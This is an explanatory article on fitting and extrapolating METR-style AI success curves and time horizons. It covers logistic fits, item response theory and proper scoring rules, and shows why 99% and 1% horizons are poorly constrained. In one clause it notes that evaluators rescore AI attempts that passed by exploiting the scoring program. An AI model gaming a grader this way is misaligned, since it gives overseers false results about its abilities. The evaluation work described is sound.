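# Fitting and Extrapolating AI Success Curves at Very Low and Very High Success Rates

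## What a success curve is and how time horizons are read from it

A success curve gives the probability that an AI system completes a task as a function of the task's difficulty. Evaluators fit the curve to a thousand or more pass-or-fail results and report one or two points on it, for instance that a system completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person ten hours. A company deciding whether to hand work to that system needs to know the task length at which it succeeds 99 times in 100. Someone worried about misuse may want to know which tasks it completes once in a thousand attempts. The fitted curve gives an estimate for both, but these estimates are usually much less reliable than those near the middle of the curve, because test results constrain the ends less.

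The best-known success curves come from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. METR measures the difficulty of a task by its human time, the time a skilled person needs to complete it. An attempt is one run of an AI system on one task, scored as success or failure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the human time at which the success curve equals a chosen probability. A system succeeds on half of its attempts at tasks whose human time equals its 50% horizon, and on 99 in 100 at its 99% horizon. The horizon for any probability p is called the p-horizon. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The system's own working time is usually different, because AI systems typically finish the tasks they complete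 several times faster than people do.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) defines the success curve for a given AI system and distribution of tasks. The curve's value at human time t is the probability that the system succeeds in one attempt at a task drawn from that distribution, given that the task's human time is t. If the curve falls steadily as t grows, each probability p corresponds to exactly one human time, called the p-horizon. The probability is an average over tasks as well as attempts, so a 50% success rate can mix tasks the system always completes with tasks it never does. A horizon depends on both the system and the task distribution, so the same system would have a different horizon on legal work or computational biology.

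### From tasks to a fitted curve

METR starts with a suite of tasks that a program can score. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 release, enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks, grouped into 79 families of similar tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. Another 157 come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that take from about a minute to 30 hours. The remaining five are eight-hour machine-learning research problems from the RE-Bench benchmark. Kwa and colleagues list examples that include looking up a fact on Wikipedia (1 minute), fixing the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation (9 minutes), writing a script to convert data between formats (56 minutes) and speeding up a trading backtest with custom GPU code (8 hours).

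Each task then needs a human completion time. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks under timed conditions. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. Kwa and colleagues chose this average because the times are roughly log-normal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. They left out failed attempts partly because many people failed for reasons that would not apply to an AI system: they lacked the expertise, or they gave up early under a pay scheme that made quitting worthwhile. But on the longest tasks, often fewer than half of the human attempts succeeded, and the successful times probably understate the difficulty.

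METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and used expert estimates instead. These estimates are concentrated among the longest tasks, where they do the most harm. METR had measured times for only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more. In a 2026 research note on its own modelling choices, METR estimated that about 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of the task's true length, and about 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation, which widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%.

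Human task times also depend on who does the task. When METR compared its contractors with the maintainers of one of its own code repositories, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same issues. METR's human times are therefore those of a capable newcomer, such as a freelancer or a new hire. A ten-hour task in the suite might take an insider an hour or two.

The AI systems get the same instructions as the people, along with software that lets them run commands and edit files. Each system makes eight independent attempts per task in METR's original paper, and six under the procedure on its current results page. Some tasks are graded on a scale, and METR converts those scores to pass or fail using a threshold meant to represent human performance. For the RE-Bench problems, the threshold is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Reviewers also look for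 attempts that passed by exploiting the scoring program, and rescore them where necessary.

Results on tasks in the same family tend to be correlated, so METR weights each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family. Sixteen variants of one puzzle therefore count as much as four unrelated tasks. METR then fits a logistic curve to each AI system's results separately. The curve has two parameters, h and β, which the next part explains. METR chooses the values that maximize the weighted sum of S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p) over all tasks, where S is the share of attempts at a task that succeeded and p is the probability of success the curve assigns to it. This is maximum likelihood, equivalent to minimizing log loss.

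METR estimates the uncertainty in a horizon with a bootstrap, which resamples the existing data to imitate drawing a new sample. Each repetition draws task families at random with replacement, then tasks within those families, then attempts within those tasks, and refits the curve. The spread of the horizons over many repetitions gives the interval. On the 1.1 suite, Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. The interval reflects chance in which tasks are in the suite, which METR regards as the largest source of uncertainty. It does not account for noise in the human times or the possibility that the logistic curve has the wrong shape.

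Until March 2026, the fit mistakenly included a penalty on large values of β. Such penalties are a standard way to keep estimates stable, but this one made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20% and raised the 80% horizons of nearly all systems, which shows how much horizon estimates depend on β.

### The curve and its inversion

Write t for a task's human time. METR's curve is

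p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The other number, β, is the slope, and it is easiest to see in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)): 0 at 50%, about 1.4 at 80%, 4.6 at 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%, with the same values below zero for 20%, 1% and 0.1%. Taking log-odds of both sides of the formula gives

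ln(p/(1 − p)) = β(ln h − ln t).

The log-odds of success fall linearly with the logarithm of human time, and β is the rate of decline. With β = 0.8, doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of success by 2^(−0.8), or about 0.57.

To find a p-horizon, solve for t. Dividing by β and rearranging gives ln t = ln h − (1/β) ln(p/(1 − p)), and exponentiating both sides gives

t_p = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β).

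The system from the opening has h = 10 hours, or 600 minutes. If β = 0.8, the exponent 1/β is 1.25. For p = 0.8, the bracket (1 − p)/p is 0.25, and 0.25^1.25 is about 0.177, so the 80% horizon is 0.177 × 600 minutes, or about 106 minutes. For p = 0.99, the bracket is 1/99, and (1/99)^1.25 is about 0.0032, so the 99% horizon is about 1.9 minutes, compared with a 50% horizon of ten hours.

The slope matters more the further one goes from the middle. Here are the horizons for the same ten-hour system under three slopes:

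| Success rate | β = 0.6 | β = 0.8 | β = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 17 seconds | 1.9 minutes | 6.1 minutes |
| 80% | 60 minutes | 106 minutes | 150 minutes |
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 20% | 101 hours | 57 hours | 40 hours |
| 1% | 21,200 hours | 3,120 hours | 990 hours |

Fits to real data include slopes from about 0.6 to 1. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which implies slopes between about 0.8 and 1. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, METR's figures of roughly 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80% imply a slope near 0.6. If the 50% horizon stays fixed, lowering the slope from 1 to 0.6 shortens the 80% horizon by a factor of 2.5 and the 99% horizon by a factor of 21.

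The 1.9-minute figure would be poorly supported even if the slope were known exactly, because it comes almost entirely from the assumption that the line stays straight. Direct evidence would have to come from tasks of about two minutes, which were scarce in the original suite. Kwa and colleagues describe a gap between the single-step tasks, mostly 2 to 15 seconds long, and the HCAST tasks, mostly longer than four minutes. Adding tasks would help only slowly. Ten tasks of the right length with six attempts each give 60 attempts, in which a system that is 99% reliable fails 0.6 times on average and one that is 98% reliable fails 1.2 times. That is too few attempts to tell the two systems apart, yet with β = 0.8 the 98% horizon is 4.6 minutes, more than twice the 99% horizon of 1.9 minutes.

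The logistic curve also places the 99% horizon exactly as far below h on a logarithmic scale as the 1% horizon is above it, here a factor of 312 in each direction. AI systems need not have this symmetry, and other curves that lack it fit the middle about as well.

### Item response theory

METR borrowed its method from item response theory, the statistics of educational testing. Test designers rarely know in advance how hard a question is, so they estimate the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the students together, from a table of who got what right. In the common two-parameter form, the probability that student j answers question i correctly is σ(a_i(θ_j − d_i)), where θ_j is the student's ability, d_i is the question's difficulty, and a_i is a slope that is large when the question sharply separates more able from less able students. A three-parameter form adds a chance of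 guessing correctly. A few of METR's shortest tasks are multiple-choice questions with a 25% chance of a correct guess, but METR leaves guessing out because only GPT-2 and GPT-3 are weak enough for it to matter.

METR's curve has the same form as the two-parameter model from item response theory, with two changes. It replaces the difficulty d_i with the logarithm of human time, so ability becomes ln h, which is easy to interpret because h is a length of time. It also gives each AI system its own slope, rather than each task. For the 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in Nguyen and Fithian's data, METR's model therefore needs only 52 fitted numbers, while the two-parameter model would need about 480. METR can also add a new system without changing the estimates for the old ones, whereas in item response theory new results can shift the estimated difficulty of every task.

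If each system has its own slope, two success curves can cross. A system with a 50% horizon of ten hours and a slope of 0.6 has a 99% horizon of 17 seconds, while a system with a 50% horizon of five hours and a slope of 1 has a 99% horizon of three minutes. The second system would therefore be more reliable on short tasks despite its shorter 50% horizon. This could be a real difference between the systems or the result of noise in the two slope estimates. METR's note offers some evidence that it is noise. When METR made all systems share one slope, the curves predicted results on task families left out of the fit better than curves with separate slopes did. Nguyen and Fithian saw the same improvement on all but one of their twelve measures. Curves with a shared slope cannot cross, and their 99% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every system.

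The larger drawback of METR's shortcut is that it uses human time as an imperfect proxy for how difficult a task is for AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian tested the proxy by returning to item response theory. They estimated each task's difficulty from the AI systems' results and let it depend on human time through a flexible curve. Over most of the range, the relation was close to the straight line that METR assumes. Between 2 and 30 minutes, however, it was nearly flat, so a 30-minute task was hardly harder for AI systems than a 2-minute one.

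For the ten-hour system with β = 0.8, shortening a task from 30 minutes to 2 raises the success rate from 92% to 99% on METR's straight line. A flat stretch would remove most of that gain. The evidence for the flat stretch is strongest for older systems, whose 50% horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes, so applying it to a ten-hour system is also an extrapolation. Still, the flat stretch falls within the range of human completion times that the calculation of a 99% horizon has to cross.

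### Why METR stops at 80%

METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons and nothing higher. The Q&A on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains why. A 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and harder to time people on. The result would also depend much more on choices of method and on broken tasks. More generally, Kwa and colleagues write that establishing a system's p-horizon as t requires many tasks of length t that the system completes at about the rate p. For 95% and above, that means a very large set of tasks that has almost no scoring errors and covers the population it represents.

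Scoring errors limit how high a success rate can be measured, and adding more tasks does not by itself remove that limit. If one task in a hundred has a faulty scoring program that rejects correct answers, a flawless system will measure as 99% reliable however many tasks there are. For a system that succeeds 50% of the time, the same fault lowers the measured rate by half a percentage point, which is negligible compared with the other uncertainties.

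METR also expects horizons at higher reliability to show a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates. In the original paper, their doubling times were 207 and 204 days. The expectation is reasonable, but it covers only how fast a horizon grows, not how long it is. A 99% horizon could double every seven months whether it started at 17 seconds or six minutes.

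At the other end, the suite has too few long tasks. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results page on 8 May 2026, it posted a notice there that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. Estimating a 50% horizon requires tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon, including many that the system fails, and the 1.1 suite has no task longer than 30 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the suite as nearly saturated. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR had just measured at about 12 hours. The top of that interval is more than twelve times the bottom, compared with a little over four times for Opus 4.5, which is less than three months older. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour estimate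 literally.

Horizons at low success rates exceed the longest task in the suite even sooner. With β = 0.8, the ten-hour system has a 20% horizon of 57 hours, almost twice the length of the longest task. Its 1% horizon is 3,120 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work, and METR has no human times or attempts for tasks anywhere near that length. Below a success rate of about 30%, every horizon for this system is extrapolated beyond the data.

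METR has since published newer measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), which reports how public models perform at work relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage by MIT Technology Review, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite. The longer tasks fill a gap at the upper end of the curve, although their human times are also estimates. The open-ended tasks fit the framework less easily because a success curve needs a clear pass or fail. In one of them, AI systems had to design new evaluations, which METR's researchers then judged by hand. The longer tasks also don't improve the evidence at the 99% end, which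 would require large numbers of short, cleanly scored tasks.

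## Scoring rules: how a predicted probability is graded

For the ten-hour system above, the 99% horizon is 17 seconds if the slope is 0.6 and about six minutes if the slope is 1. To choose between such curves, we need to grade predicted probabilities against results that are only pass or fail. A scoring rule does this by assigning a number to each prediction and its outcome. Here that number is a loss, so lower is better.

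Analysts use scoring rules both to fit curves and to test them. To fit a curve, they look for the parameters that give the lowest average loss on the data. To test it, they keep those parameters fixed and compute the average loss on attempts not used in the fit. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews both uses. Analysts can test a curve with a different scoring rule from the one they used to fit it. In its research note on modelling choices, METR fitted some curves with log loss and others with squared error, then graded all of them under both.

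The curve must be tested on new data because a flexible curve can always lower its loss on the data used to fit it. Holding out single tasks is not enough, since the fitting data may still include a near-copy of the held-out task. METR therefore removes one AI system's attempts on a whole task family, refits the curve, predicts the removed results, and repeats this for every family.

### Log loss and squared error

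If a curve predicts that an attempt at a task will succeed with probability p, the log loss is −ln p after a success and −ln(1 − p) after a failure. The squared error, or Brier score, is (1 − p)² after a success and p² after a failure. For a prediction of 90%, the log loss is 0.105 after a success and 2.303 after a failure, and the squared error is 0.01 after a success and 0.81 after a failure.

Both scores are proper, which means that a forecaster who knows the true probability q gets the best expected score by predicting q. For squared error, the expected loss is

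q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on p, so the minimum is at p = q. For log loss, the expected value is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and its derivative with respect to p is (p − q)/(p(1 − p)). The derivative is negative below q and positive above it, so the minimum is again at p = q. Both scores are therefore strictly proper, meaning that only p = q minimizes the expected score.

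Some plausible alternatives fail this test, such as the absolute difference between prediction and outcome. If the true probability is 90%, an honest prediction has an expected loss of 0.18 and a prediction of 100% has an expected loss of only 0.10, so the best strategy is to exaggerate. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, reject a linear score of this kind despite its intuitive appeal.

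If the true success curve has the shape the analyst assumes, minimizing either proper score will find it, given enough data. Otherwise, minimizing the two scores can produce different curves, however much data there is. The same problem arises in testing. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data. A two-parameter logistic curve is almost certainly imperfect, so the choice of score matters.

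### What a wrong probability costs

Some loss is unavoidable. Even a forecaster who knows that a system succeeds 70% of the time cannot say which attempts will fail. The part that reflects a forecasting error is the excess, meaning the expected loss from predicting p minus the expected loss from predicting the true value q. For squared error, the expression above gives it at once as (p − q)². For log loss, subtracting one expected value from the other gives

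q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is easiest to understand as money lost by betting on the wrong probability. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) describes a bettor who bets all their wealth at even odds, split between the two outcomes in proportion to the predicted probabilities. With $100 and a prediction of 80%, the bettor puts $80 on success and $20 on failure, and ends the round with $160 after a success or $40 after a failure. Over many rounds, wealth grows fastest when the split matches the true probability. The divergence is the growth lost per round, measured in the logarithm of wealth, when the split follows the prediction instead.

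Suppose an AI system succeeds on 99 of 100 attempts. A bettor who bets using a 90% chance of success on every attempt ends up with about 1/1,250 of the wealth of a bettor who uses 99%. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between 99% and 90% is about 0.0713 per attempt, which adds up to 7.13 over 100 attempts, and e^(−7.13) is about 1/1,250.

The two measures of excess loss can differ a lot:

| True rate | Predicted rate | Excess squared error | Excess log loss |
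|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59% | 0.0081 | 0.0165 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.0081 | 0.0713 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 0.000081 | 0.0026 |
| 99% | 99.9% | 0.000081 | 0.0141 |

Squared error depends only on the gap in percentage points. Predicting 90% when the true success rate is 99% receives the same penalty as a nine-point error at 50%, although it implies ten times as many failures as actually occur. Log loss penalizes the error at 99% about four times as much as the one at 50%. When the true rate is 99%, log loss also penalizes overstating reliability by 0.9 points about five times as much as understating it by the same amount, and the penalty grows without limit as the prediction approaches 100%.

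### A separate score for each threshold

Suppose a company uses a success curve to decide which tasks to give to an AI system. It hands over every task whose predicted success probability is above a threshold θ and keeps the rest. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, define an elementary score that matches this decision. The loss is θ if the company hands over a task and the system fails, 1 − θ if the company keeps a task that the system would have completed, and zero otherwise. With θ = 0.99, the loss from a failed handover is 99 times the loss from keeping a task the system would have completed.

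If the true success probability is q, handing the task over has an expected loss of θ(1 − q), and keeping it has an expected loss of (1 − θ)q. The difference is θ − q, so handing over is better exactly when q is above θ. A prediction p therefore leads to the wrong decision only if the threshold θ lies between p and q, and that mistake increases the expected loss by |θ − q|.

Elementary scores are proper, though not strictly, because any prediction on the correct side of the threshold does equally well. They are also the building blocks of all the others. Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, proved that a single method of comparing forecasters includes every proper scoring rule as a special case, along with every simple choice between two actions. In practice this means that any proper score is a weighted mixture of elementary scores. If w(θ) is the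 weight on threshold θ, the expected excess loss is

∫ (q − θ) w(θ) dθ, taken from p to q.

Setting w(θ) = 2 everywhere gives (p − q)², the excess for squared error. Setting w(θ) = 1/(θ(1 − θ)) gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

A Murphy diagram, which Ehm and colleagues introduced, plots the average elementary score against the threshold. If one forecast has the lower curve at every threshold, it is better under every proper score and for every user. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on how much weight the score gives each threshold. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from solar flare forecasting. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts beat Trinity College Dublin's on squared error, 0.184 to 0.193. But they came last on log loss, with an infinite score, because the agency had at least once given zero probability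 to what then happened. In the Murphy diagram, the Dublin forecasts do better at thresholds up to about 0.3 and the Korean ones do better above 0.5.

Researchers disagree about whether one such mistake should be disqualifying. Dimitriadis and colleagues quote the economist Reinhard Selten, who objected that log loss implies that "small differences between small probabilities should be taken very seriously", a value judgment he thought unacceptable. His objection is reasonable for many forecasts, but these differences are what matter to someone who wants to know whether a system succeeds once in a thousand attempts or once in a million.

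### Which thresholds count

Squared error weights all thresholds equally, so thresholds above 99% receive one hundredth of the total weight. Log loss gives a 99% threshold about 25 times the weight of a 50% threshold, and a 99.9% threshold about 250 times. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) describes this weighting as even on the log-odds scale. The range from 90% to 99% is 2.4 units long on that scale, so it counts as much as the range from 50% to 92%.

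A company that needs 99% reliability will keep a task itself rather than give it to an AI, whether the predicted success rate is 60% or 95%. It needs a curve that puts tasks on the correct side of 99%, so it needs a score with most of its weight near there. Squared error gives the range from 98% to 99.5% only 1.5% of its weight, and log loss gives it about a tenth of the weight that lies between 0.1% and 99.9%. A curve could therefore predict much worse than another in the range the company cares about and still get the better score under either rule, by predicting better in the middle.

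The elementary score at 99% depends on a success curve only through its 99% horizon, because the predicted probability is above 99% only for tasks shorter than that horizon. For the ten-hour system, this horizon is 1.9 minutes with a slope of 0.8 and 6.1 minutes with a slope of 1, so the two curves lead to different decisions at this threshold only for tasks between those lengths.

That precision makes the ranking of the two curves sensitive to a single result. Suppose the test data include ten tasks in this interval, with six attempts at each. If all 60 attempts succeed, the steeper curve has a total loss of zero and the shallower one a loss of 0.60, for 60 missed opportunities at 0.01 each. If one attempt fails, the steeper curve's loss rises to 0.99 and the shallower curve's falls to 0.59, which reverses the ranking. A faulty scoring program that marks one success as a failure has the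 same effect.

Averaging over a range of thresholds makes the result somewhat less fragile, and Flores and colleagues derive versions of both scores that do this. For squared error, the analyst raises every prediction below the range to its lower end, lowers every prediction above the range to its upper end, and then computes the squared error as usual. Apart from a fixed offset and scaling, this equals the average elementary score over the range.

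Restricting the range of thresholds can change which forecast scores best. Flores and colleagues compared four models of breast cancer risk for deciding who should receive the preventive drug tamoxifen. The risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile varies across clinical guidelines from 1.66% to 3%. Over all thresholds, a model tuned to a 2% threshold had the worst log loss, 0.193 compared with 0.155 or 0.156 for the other three. Over the range from 1.66% to 3%, it had the best, 0.0123 compared with 0.0153. The same reversal could happen with two success curves near 99%, but detecting it requires enough attempts at tasks that the system almost always completes.

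### Nguyen and Fithian's comparison

Nguyen and Fithian used these tools on METR's public data in October 2026. They compared two models of their own with a baseline, the logistic curve with one slope shared by all AI systems. Model 1 keeps the shared slope but lets difficulty follow a flexible curve (a spline) in human time instead of a straight line. Model 2 is their item response model, which also gives each task its own difficulty and averages over those difficulties to get the success curve.

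They divided the 79 task families into five groups of about equal size. For each group, they fitted the models to the other four and scored the predictions on that group. They used log loss, squared error and elementary scores at two thresholds, 0.5 and 0.8. Because elementary scores at a single threshold are noisy, they averaged each over a window extending 0.05 either side of its threshold. Combining these four scores with three ways of weighting the tasks gave twelve measures.

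Both models had a lower average loss than the baseline on all twelve measures. This is weaker evidence than twelve independent results would be, because every measure uses the same attempts and the same five groups, and because log loss and squared error are mixtures of elementary scores. On the Murphy diagram, the gain is at thresholds above 0.4, where the new models do better than the baseline almost everywhere. Nguyen and Fithian note that this partly explains the results on log loss and squared error.

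The gain is also uneven across AI systems. Much of it comes from six older systems with 50% horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, for which the straight line fits worst. For most systems, the confidence interval for the difference includes zero, and for the strongest systems the three fitted curves nearly coincide. The comparison is good evidence that a straight line misdescribes how difficulty rises with human time in METR's suite, but it gives little reason to prefer one of the three curves for a current system.

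It provides even less evidence about the ends. With the windows included, the threshold scores cover 0.45 to 0.55 and 0.75 to 0.85, and none of the twelve measures isolates predictions below 0.45 or above 0.85. A window of the same width would not fit around 0.99, since it would run past 1. The Murphy diagram does not solve this problem either, because elementary scores shrink towards the ends. At a threshold of 0.99, a curve that never recommends a handover has an average loss of at most 0.01, so even a large relative improvement on it would barely show on the plot. Log loss includes the ends but averages them with the rest of the range.

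A score also cannot grade predictions for which there are no results. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) used the 1.1 data to fit four models of how horizons grow over time. The models' total log scores on held-out data differed by at most about six points, and their squared errors were almost the same, but their forecasts of future horizons differed greatly.

### Weighting the tasks

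An average score also depends on how the tasks are weighted. All three of Nguyen and Fithian's weightings divide by the number of attempts, so running a task more often does not increase its influence. They differ in how they treat families of related tasks. Equal weight per task makes a family of sixteen tasks count sixteen times as much as a single unrelated task, while equal weight per family makes them count the same. METR's square-root weighting falls between the two.

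Weighting every task equally measures how well a curve predicts a task drawn at random from the suite, where large families dominate. Weighting every family equally measures how well the curve predicts a task from a randomly chosen family, which is closer to the situation of someone facing an unfamiliar kind of work. Square-root weighting is a compromise between the two and has no such simple interpretation.

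The weighting of tasks can change which model scores better. METR's separate slopes beat the shared slope on only one measure, the elementary score at 0.5 with equal weight per task. With either of the other two weightings, the shared slope won at the same threshold.

A weighted score stays proper as long as the weights depend only on the task. Weights that depend on the outcome can make it improper. For example, if an analyst interested in rare failures grades curves only on the failed attempts, the best prediction is a 0% chance of success on every task.

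All three weightings also count the 26 AI systems equally, so an improvement for a 2023 system counts as much as one for a system released this year. A company choosing a curve for one current system would do better to score that system alone, with weights that match the company's own work. If nine tenths of the tasks it plans to hand over take less than ten minutes, those tasks should make up nine tenths of the score. But this leaves a smaller sample, and the intervals for single systems are already too wide to tell the curves apart.

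## Why least squares says little about probabilities near zero and one

Least squares fits a curve by minimizing squared error. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, originally used it for its index of AI capabilities, and METR has tried it on the time-horizon data. It gives sensible 50% horizons, but results on very easy and very hard tasks hardly affect the fit, so the 99% and 1% horizons are mostly extrapolations from tasks of middling difficulty.

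Least squares constrains probabilities near zero and one only weakly, partly because squared error depends only on the gap in percentage points between the predicted and true rates. Suppose a system completes a task once in a thousand attempts and the curve predicts once in a hundred. The excess squared error is (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081. A curve that predicts 50% when the true rate is 50.9% has the same excess. Under log loss, the excess is 0.0067 for the first error and 0.00016 for the second, so the first is about 40 times as large.

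The two mistakes differ greatly in size when measured in human time. For the ten-hour system with β = 0.8, the 50% and 50.9% horizons differ by less than 5%, but the 0.1% horizon is about 56,000 hours, 18 times the 1% horizon of 3,120 hours.

### How strongly one result moves the curve

A fitting program adjusts the curve in small steps that reduce the loss. How strongly a single result pulls on the curve depends on the derivative of its loss with respect to the predicted log-odds z. Since p = σ(z), the derivative of p with respect to z is p(1 − p). With the outcome y coded 1 for success and 0 for failure, the chain rule gives

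squared error: 2(p − y)p(1 − p)

log loss: p − y.

The factor p(1 − p) is missing from the second line because the derivative of log loss with respect to p has the same factor in its denominator, and the two cancel. For squared error nothing cancels it, and it goes to zero at both ends. Here is the pull of one failure:

| Predicted success rate | Squared error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
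| 67% | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 0.020 | 0.99 |
| 99.9% | 0.002 | 0.999 |

Under squared error, a failure affects the fit most when the predicted success rate is two thirds. Above that rate, the more surprising a failure is, the less it affects the fit.

More data near zero and one does not help a least-squares fit much. Suppose a curve predicts 99.9% success on tasks where the system really succeeds 99% of the time. Over a thousand attempts at those tasks, the expected total gradient with respect to the predicted log-odds is 9 under log loss. Under squared error it is 0.018, less than a tenth of the gradient from a single failure on a task with a predicted rate of 50%.

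Very short tasks have extra leverage on the slope because a result's effect on β is its pull multiplied by ln h − ln t, the task's log distance from the 50% horizon. But this distance grows slowly as the predicted success rate approaches one. A task with a predicted rate of 99.9% is only about five times as far from h as a task with a predicted rate of 80%. A failure at 99.9% therefore moves the slope about six times as much as a failure at 80% under log loss, but only about one twenty-sixth as much under squared error.

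### Noise in observed success rates

Least squares is equivalent to maximum likelihood if every observed rate has normally distributed noise of the same size. Success rates don't meet this condition, because the rate observed in n independent attempts has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true rate. With 100 attempts, the standard deviation is 5 percentage points at a true rate of 50%, 1 point at 99% and 0.3 points at 99.9%.

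A system with a true success rate of 50% will often succeed only 45 times in 100 attempts, but a system with a true rate of 99% has less than a one in a thousand chance of succeeding 94 times or fewer. Least squares penalizes both five-point shortfalls equally, although the second is strong evidence that the predicted rate is wrong.

The standard remedy is to divide each squared gap by the variance of the observed result. Since that variance depends on the unknown p, the program estimates it from the current curve, refits the curve, and repeats until the curve stops changing. The division cancels the factor p(1 − p) in the pull, and the procedure ends at the same curve as minimizing log loss. If all the tasks have success rates between 20% and 80%, this weighting makes little difference, because p(1 − p) varies only from 0.16 to 0.25.

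### An example with 1,250 attempts

Suppose a system makes 250 attempts at each of five task lengths, and an analyst compares two logistic curves that both have a 50% horizon of ten hours. The steeper curve, with β = 1, has a 99% horizon of 6.1 minutes. The shallower curve, with β = 0.7, has a 99% horizon of 51 seconds, about one seventh as long.

| Human time | Successes in 250 | Observed rate | Steep curve | Shallow curve |
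|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 250 | 100% | 99.7% | 98.2% |
| 1 hour | 218 | 87.2% | 90.9% | 83.4% |
| 4 hours | 171 | 68.4% | 71.4% | 65.5% |
| 10 hours | 125 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 30 hours | 71 | 28.4% | 25.0% | 31.7% |

The average squared error is 0.15691 for the steep curve and 0.15696 for the shallow one. If the one-hour tasks had produced 217 successes instead of 218, the shallow curve would have had the lower error.

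Log loss separates the two curves more clearly. Their totals differ by 3.1, so the results are about 22 times as probable under the steep curve. With one fewer success on the one-hour tasks, they would still be 11 times as probable. The difference comes from the two-minute tasks, where all 250 attempts succeeded. The shallow curve implies four or five failures in those attempts, and the chance of seeing none is about 1%. In squared error, the 250 successes together count for about half as much as the one changed result at an hour.

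A slope between the two fits better than either. Least squares barely uses the two-minute tasks, although they are the only ones in the table with success rates anywhere near 99%. A least-squares fit to all five rows gives a 99% horizon of 2.5 minutes, and deleting the two-minute row leaves it practically unchanged. With log loss, the same deletion lowers the 99% horizon from 3.2 minutes to 2.5.

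### Regressing the log-odds

A logistic curve is a straight line in log-odds, but the alternative of converting each observed rate to log-odds and fitting a line fails when a rate is 100% or 0%, because its log-odds are then plus or minus infinity. With six attempts per task, a system that is 99% reliable gets a perfect score on 94% of its tasks. Dropping those tasks makes things worse, because the ones that remain each have at least one failure and so have observed rates of at most 83%.

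A common correction adds half a success and half a failure to every task. Six successes in six attempts then become 6.5 successes and 0.5 failures, a rate of 93%, whether the true rate is 95% or 99.99%. The corrected rate for a perfect score also rises with the number of attempts, from 94% for eight out of eight to 99.8% for 250 out of 250. When attempts are few, the correction moves estimates near zero and one towards 50% and makes the fitted slope too shallow.

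Another correction, clipping, replaces 100% with a chosen value just below it. Choosing 99.9% gives log-odds of 6.9, while 99.99% gives 9.2. Nothing in the data favours either value, but the clipped points strongly affect the slope because they lie far from the middle.

Unweighted regression on log-odds also makes the opposite error from least squares on rates, because it gives too much weight to points near zero and one, where observed log-odds are noisiest. Their variance is roughly 1/(np(1 − p)), so with 100 attempts the standard deviation is 0.2 at a 50% success rate and about 1 at 99%. Log loss needs no weights, and it needs no correction for perfect scores because a perfect score in n attempts adds a finite amount, −n ln p, to the total.

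### The case for least squares

The comparison so far has assumed that the true curve is logistic. If it is not, fitting the ends more closely can make the fit worse in the middle. With log loss, a few failures on tasks with predicted success rates near one can flatten the whole curve and shift even its 50% horizon. Those failures have little effect on a least-squares fit, which is a good reason to use least squares when an analyst needs only the 50% horizon and suspects that failures on trivial tasks come from faulty scoring.

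In March 2026, METR included two least-squares fits among eleven alternatives to its standard method. Both minimize the weighted squared difference between predicted and observed success rates on each task. One keeps the logistic curve, while the other replaces it with the Cauchy curve, ½ + arctan(x)/π, which approaches 0 and 1 much more slowly.

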